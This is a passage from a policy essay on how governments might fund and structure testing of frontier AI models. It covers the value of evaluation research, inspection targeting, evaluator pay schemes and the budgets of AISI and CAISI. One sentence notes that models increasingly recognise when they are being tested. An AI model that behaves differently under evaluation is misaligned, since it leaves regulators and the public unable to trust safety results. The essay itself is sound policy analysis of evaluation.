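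| Rewards for finding faults | Tests are informative | Favours common or dramatic faults |

None of these gives anyone the power to hold back a model, so they help only if the developer or an authority acts on the result.

### Better tests and more tests

Research on testing methods improves every later test that uses them. In the running example, raising sensitivity by 0.1 is worth 0.5 per model if someone acts on every flag, and nothing if nobody does. That 0.5 equals $50 million if a safe release is worth $1 billion to the public. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.05 is worth almost as much, 0.45, because nine in ten models are safe. Developers underinvest in this research because their rivals can use it too, which is a standard reason for public funding.

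The returns diminish. Suppose a test catches 40% of dangerous models, and each round of research halves the share it misses.

| Round of research | Sensitivity afterwards | Gain in welfare per model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Fourth | 0.96 | 0.19 |

If a round costs $200 million and ten models benefit, the cost is $20 million per model, so the first three rounds are worth funding and the fourth is just short of worthwhile. If 20 models benefit, the fourth is worth funding as well. But test methods become less sensitive as models get better at recognising tests, so part of each year's research only offsets that decline.

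Actual programmes are much smaller. AISI's Challenge Fund offers outside researchers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund covers AI security broadly, so only part of the money can go to better tests.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares grants like these with other ways of developing tests. Grants encourage new evaluators and experimental approaches, but the funder has less control over quality. A state body can use classified information and is independent of AI companies, but it is expensive and does little to build outside expertise. AI companies have the expertise and can develop tests cheaply, but they have a conflict of interest. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore want public bodies to do more where preventing the harm matters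 most and private testers have other incentives.

Paying for more runs of existing tests is a riskier use of public money, because developers might have paid for them anyway. The subsidy would then mostly move money from taxpayers to shareholders. That transfer is not in itself a loss to the public as a whole, but raising taxes discourages work and investment. Suppose this costs the public an extra 0.3 per unit of tax, and the government pays the full cost of 1 for every test. A test that would not otherwise have happened is worth 3.1 − 1 = 2.1 before the tax cost. If 70% of the tests would have happened anyway, the subsidy gains an average of 0.63 per model and loses 0.3. If more than about 86% would have happened anyway, it does net harm.

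Subsidizing the leading developers makes the most sense for tests they neglect, such as trials of whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

In Gujarat, changing how plants hired and paid auditors made the auditors more honest. The state also provides evidence on what happens when a government pays for more checks. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double its inspection rate at some plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of choosing which plants received them.

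The experiment began in August 2009 and covered 960 plants, with 480 in the group given extra inspections, according to Duflo and colleagues' supplement (2018). The plants had averaged about 1.2 inspections each in the year before. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant belonged to, so they could not treat the extra inspections as less important.

The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. Among plants that had not also received a letter reminding them of the limits, 62% of final pollution readings in the group with extra inspections met the legal limit, compared with about 60% in the ordinary group. A gap that small could be due to chance. The reminder letters had no significant effect either.

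Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it suspected most might get ten. The random inspections reached many ordinary plants and found fewer extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues estimate, using a model fitted to the data, that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator achieved this despite having poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

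The regulator also did nothing about many of the violations it found. The supplement divides each case into rounds in which the regulator could warn the plant, punish it, inspect it again or leave it alone. It left the plant alone in about 83% of rounds, and in roughly 70% even when the last reading was more than five times the legal limit. An extra inspection that uncovers a moderate violation achieves little if the regulator wouldn't punish the plant for it.

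### Testing every model or only the riskiest

A similar calculation applies to AI. Suppose a regulator can identify the 20 riskiest of 100 models. Eight of these 20 are dangerous, but only two of the other 80 are, so one in ten is still dangerous overall. The regulator can hold back a model only if the test flags it, and each test costs 1.

| Models tested | Gain from holding back flagged models | Cost of testing | Net gain |
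|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 310 | 100 | 210 |
| The 20 riskiest | 308 | 20 | 288 |
| 20 at random | 62 | 20 | 42 |

Almost all the benefit of testing comes from the 20 riskier models. Among the other 80, the benefits lost to false alarms nearly cancel the harm avoided. But the regulator has to pick at least 15 of the 20 correctly to do better than by testing all 100.

Regulators don't always inspect where it would help most. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a 2017 conference paper on American workplace inspections, used machine learning to estimate where inspections prevent the most injuries. In its simulation, inspections could have averted 66% more injuries at no extra cost if the safety agency had chosen different sites.

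An AI regulator would probably find targeting harder than a pollution regulator does. A factory that polluted heavily last year is a good one to inspect this year, but a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Officials who choose whom to test can also favour their friends, and developers that expect to escape testing may take less care. Randomly testing a few models judged low-risk would reduce that carelessness and show the regulator whether its judgments were right.

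There are also far fewer frontier AI models to check than factories in Gujarat. A regulator could therefore require short, cheap tests of every frontier model and reserve slow, expensive ones for models that do something new or worrying. Compute thresholds and the EU's exemptions from external evaluation already focus testing on certain models to some extent.

### How to pay an evaluator

A government that pays private evaluators has to give them a reason to test thoroughly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use game theory to compare ways of doing this. In their model, a thorough evaluator spends 1 more than a careless one and catches 60% of unsafe companies in their main example, while the careless one catches none. AI companies can see which kind of evaluator they face before they decide how safe to be. In the most important case, they behave safely only if the evaluator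 is thorough. With a government payment of 1.2, the evaluators earn the following:

| When the government pays | Thorough evaluator's profit | Careless evaluator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Always, but it takes the money back if an unsafe company slips through | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat fee gives evaluators no reason to do good work, since they earn more by spending less on it. Paying evaluators only when they catch unsafe behaviour also fails. A thorough evaluator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it has nobody to catch and earns nothing. It then stops being thorough, and the companies become unsafe again. The third scheme works because it also pays evaluators for the unsafe behaviour they deter.

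Paying for catches works better if companies would be unsafe no matter who tested them. In that case, with a payment of 2, a thorough evaluator would expect to make 0.2 from catches. Under the third scheme it would lose 0.28, because it keeps its fee only if it catches both of the competing companies it oversees.

The third scheme also depends on the government discovering what the evaluator missed. In the main case, the payment is 1.2, and a careless evaluator that expects the government to discover half of its misses expects to keep 0.6, compared with the 0.2 it would earn by being thorough. Being thorough pays better only if the government discovers more than 83% of misses. A payment of 5 would lower that threshold to 20%, but Bova and colleagues warn that very generous payments lead to over-regulation, in which evaluators slow companies down even where the risks are low.

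So the government must either have its own testing body repeat some of the evaluators' work or wait for accidents to reveal the evaluators' mistakes. The scheme also needs a mandate, because every AI company in the model must use an evaluator. The simulations have 50 evaluators and 50 companies learning from each other's success, whereas frontier AI has few of either.

Governments could also reward outsiders who find faults, but rewards for finding rare dangers would have to be very large. In the running example, 2 of the 83 models that pass the test are dangerous. If a team spent $1 million searching one of the 83 and was certain to find any danger in it, it would need a reward of $41.5 million to break even on average. Smaller rewards are enough for common faults such as jailbreaks, but a regulator learns little from another jailbreak.

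Rewards also influence which tests people run. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators already have too much reason to look for dramatic abilities. A frightening result gets attention whether the model misbehaves 1% or 50% of the time, but estimating the expected harm requires knowing the rate. Developers can benefit from such results too, because a model that seems dangerous also seems powerful. A government that paid only for alarming findings would make this worse. It could instead pay evaluators to measure how often a model misbehaves, with the same payment whatever they find.

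Leicht also notes that many prominent evaluators share donors with groups that campaign for testing. Public money could make evaluators less dependent on those donors, but it would give them a reason to please the government.

### Testers without much power

The two best-known state testing bodies differ greatly in size. Britain's AISI has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to its parent department's July annual report (DSIT, 2026). That is about one model a month since AISI was founded.

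Its American counterpart, CAISI, received $10 million from Congress for the 2026 financial year, as Members of the U.S. House (2026) noted in a letter asking for more. IFP, a think tank, puts the centre's total funding for the year at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that even a "limited" version of the centre needs $26 million a year. The Trump administration has asked for $27 million for 2027, in a request that includes 34 new posts for AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

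FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million for the centre, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Spread over ten models a year, even that would cost only 0.1 per model in the running example. The example doesn't measure how much the extra money would improve the tests, but it suggests that even a small improvement could be worth paying for.

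A larger budget would not by itself give CAISI more say in decisions. The U.S. Department of Commerce set it up to test models under voluntary agreements with developers. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House reined in the unit in June, a week after the president's order on AI testing. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable only days before the government forced it offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, in which CAISI was only peripherally involved. Better tests would have added little to a decision that depended mainly on that struggle.

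AISI's record shows how much a well-funded tester can do with developers' consent. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of the few organisations to examine Mythos and Fable before Anthropic released them (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another minister said in March that its tests had found many vulnerabilities in developers' models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

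Some British politicians doubt that this is enough. According to Westminster Brief, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of the images were already illegal. The episode is weak evidence about AISI's tests of hacking or biology, which measure different dangers. But even if AISI had predicted the problem, it could not have delayed the release. Computer Weekly reported in July that AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which may give it more influence.

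### Taxpayers or developers

Governments don't have to use general taxation to pay for tests. Thurnherr and colleagues present an argument that AI companies should bear most of the cost because they gain the most from advanced models. They stress that a company can pay for a test without running it. Under a levy, developers would pay into a fund and a public authority would choose the evaluators, so an evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing the developer it tests.

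Developers could easily afford a levy. If five developers each had $5 billion in annual revenue and together had to raise $100 million, they would pay 0.4% of their revenue. A levy based on revenue would also burden small developers less than a fixed fee per test. But a testing body that gets all its money from a few companies may become reluctant to upset them, so a legislature should set the rate in law rather than leave it to yearly negotiation.

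The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors under the June executive order, with no money from developers. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers they would assess. But they do depend on the government, so they would be better able to resist pressure from a developer than from officials who want to help or punish one.

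### When money can replace a duty

A subsidy can achieve the same result as a duty to test if only cost stops a developer from testing. In the running example, a developer acts on a flag only if it expects to bear more than 11.25 of the harm, and pays for its own test only if it expects to bear more than 23.75. The table gives welfare per model after subtracting the test's cost of 1, ignoring the cost of raising taxes.

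| Harm the developer expects to bear | No policy | Free test | Duty to test, no power to block | Duty to test, with power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 11.25 | 4 | 4 if it refuses the test; 3 if it takes the test and ignores the result | 3 | 6.1 |
| 11.25 to 23.75 | 4 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| More than 23.75 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

Paying for the test and requiring it work equally well in the middle row, and neither is necessary in the bottom row. In the top row, where the most dangerous conduct is likely, neither works unless somebody can block the release.

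The middle row may apply to fewer cases than it appears to. A grant covers the tester's bill but not the sales a developer loses while it waits, which can be far larger. A developer worried about delay will turn down even a free test if it takes too long. Developers that suspect they would fail will also tend to stay out of voluntary schemes.

Testing without consequences may do harm in the long run. Leicht argues that each time a developer releases a model despite a worrying result and no disaster follows, people get used to ignoring such results. He wants every evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to releasing it without limits. Since he wrote, Anthropic has restricted one model after tests and the US government has forced another offline, so developers and officials don't ignore every warning. A public tester could still adopt his suggestion without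 new powers, and outsiders could then see how often developers followed its recommendations.

A duty to test also requires funding, both for the authority's own staff and for training outside evaluators. Europe's Code of Practice lets developers skip external evaluation when they can't find a qualified evaluator, so training more of them would make the duty harder to avoid.
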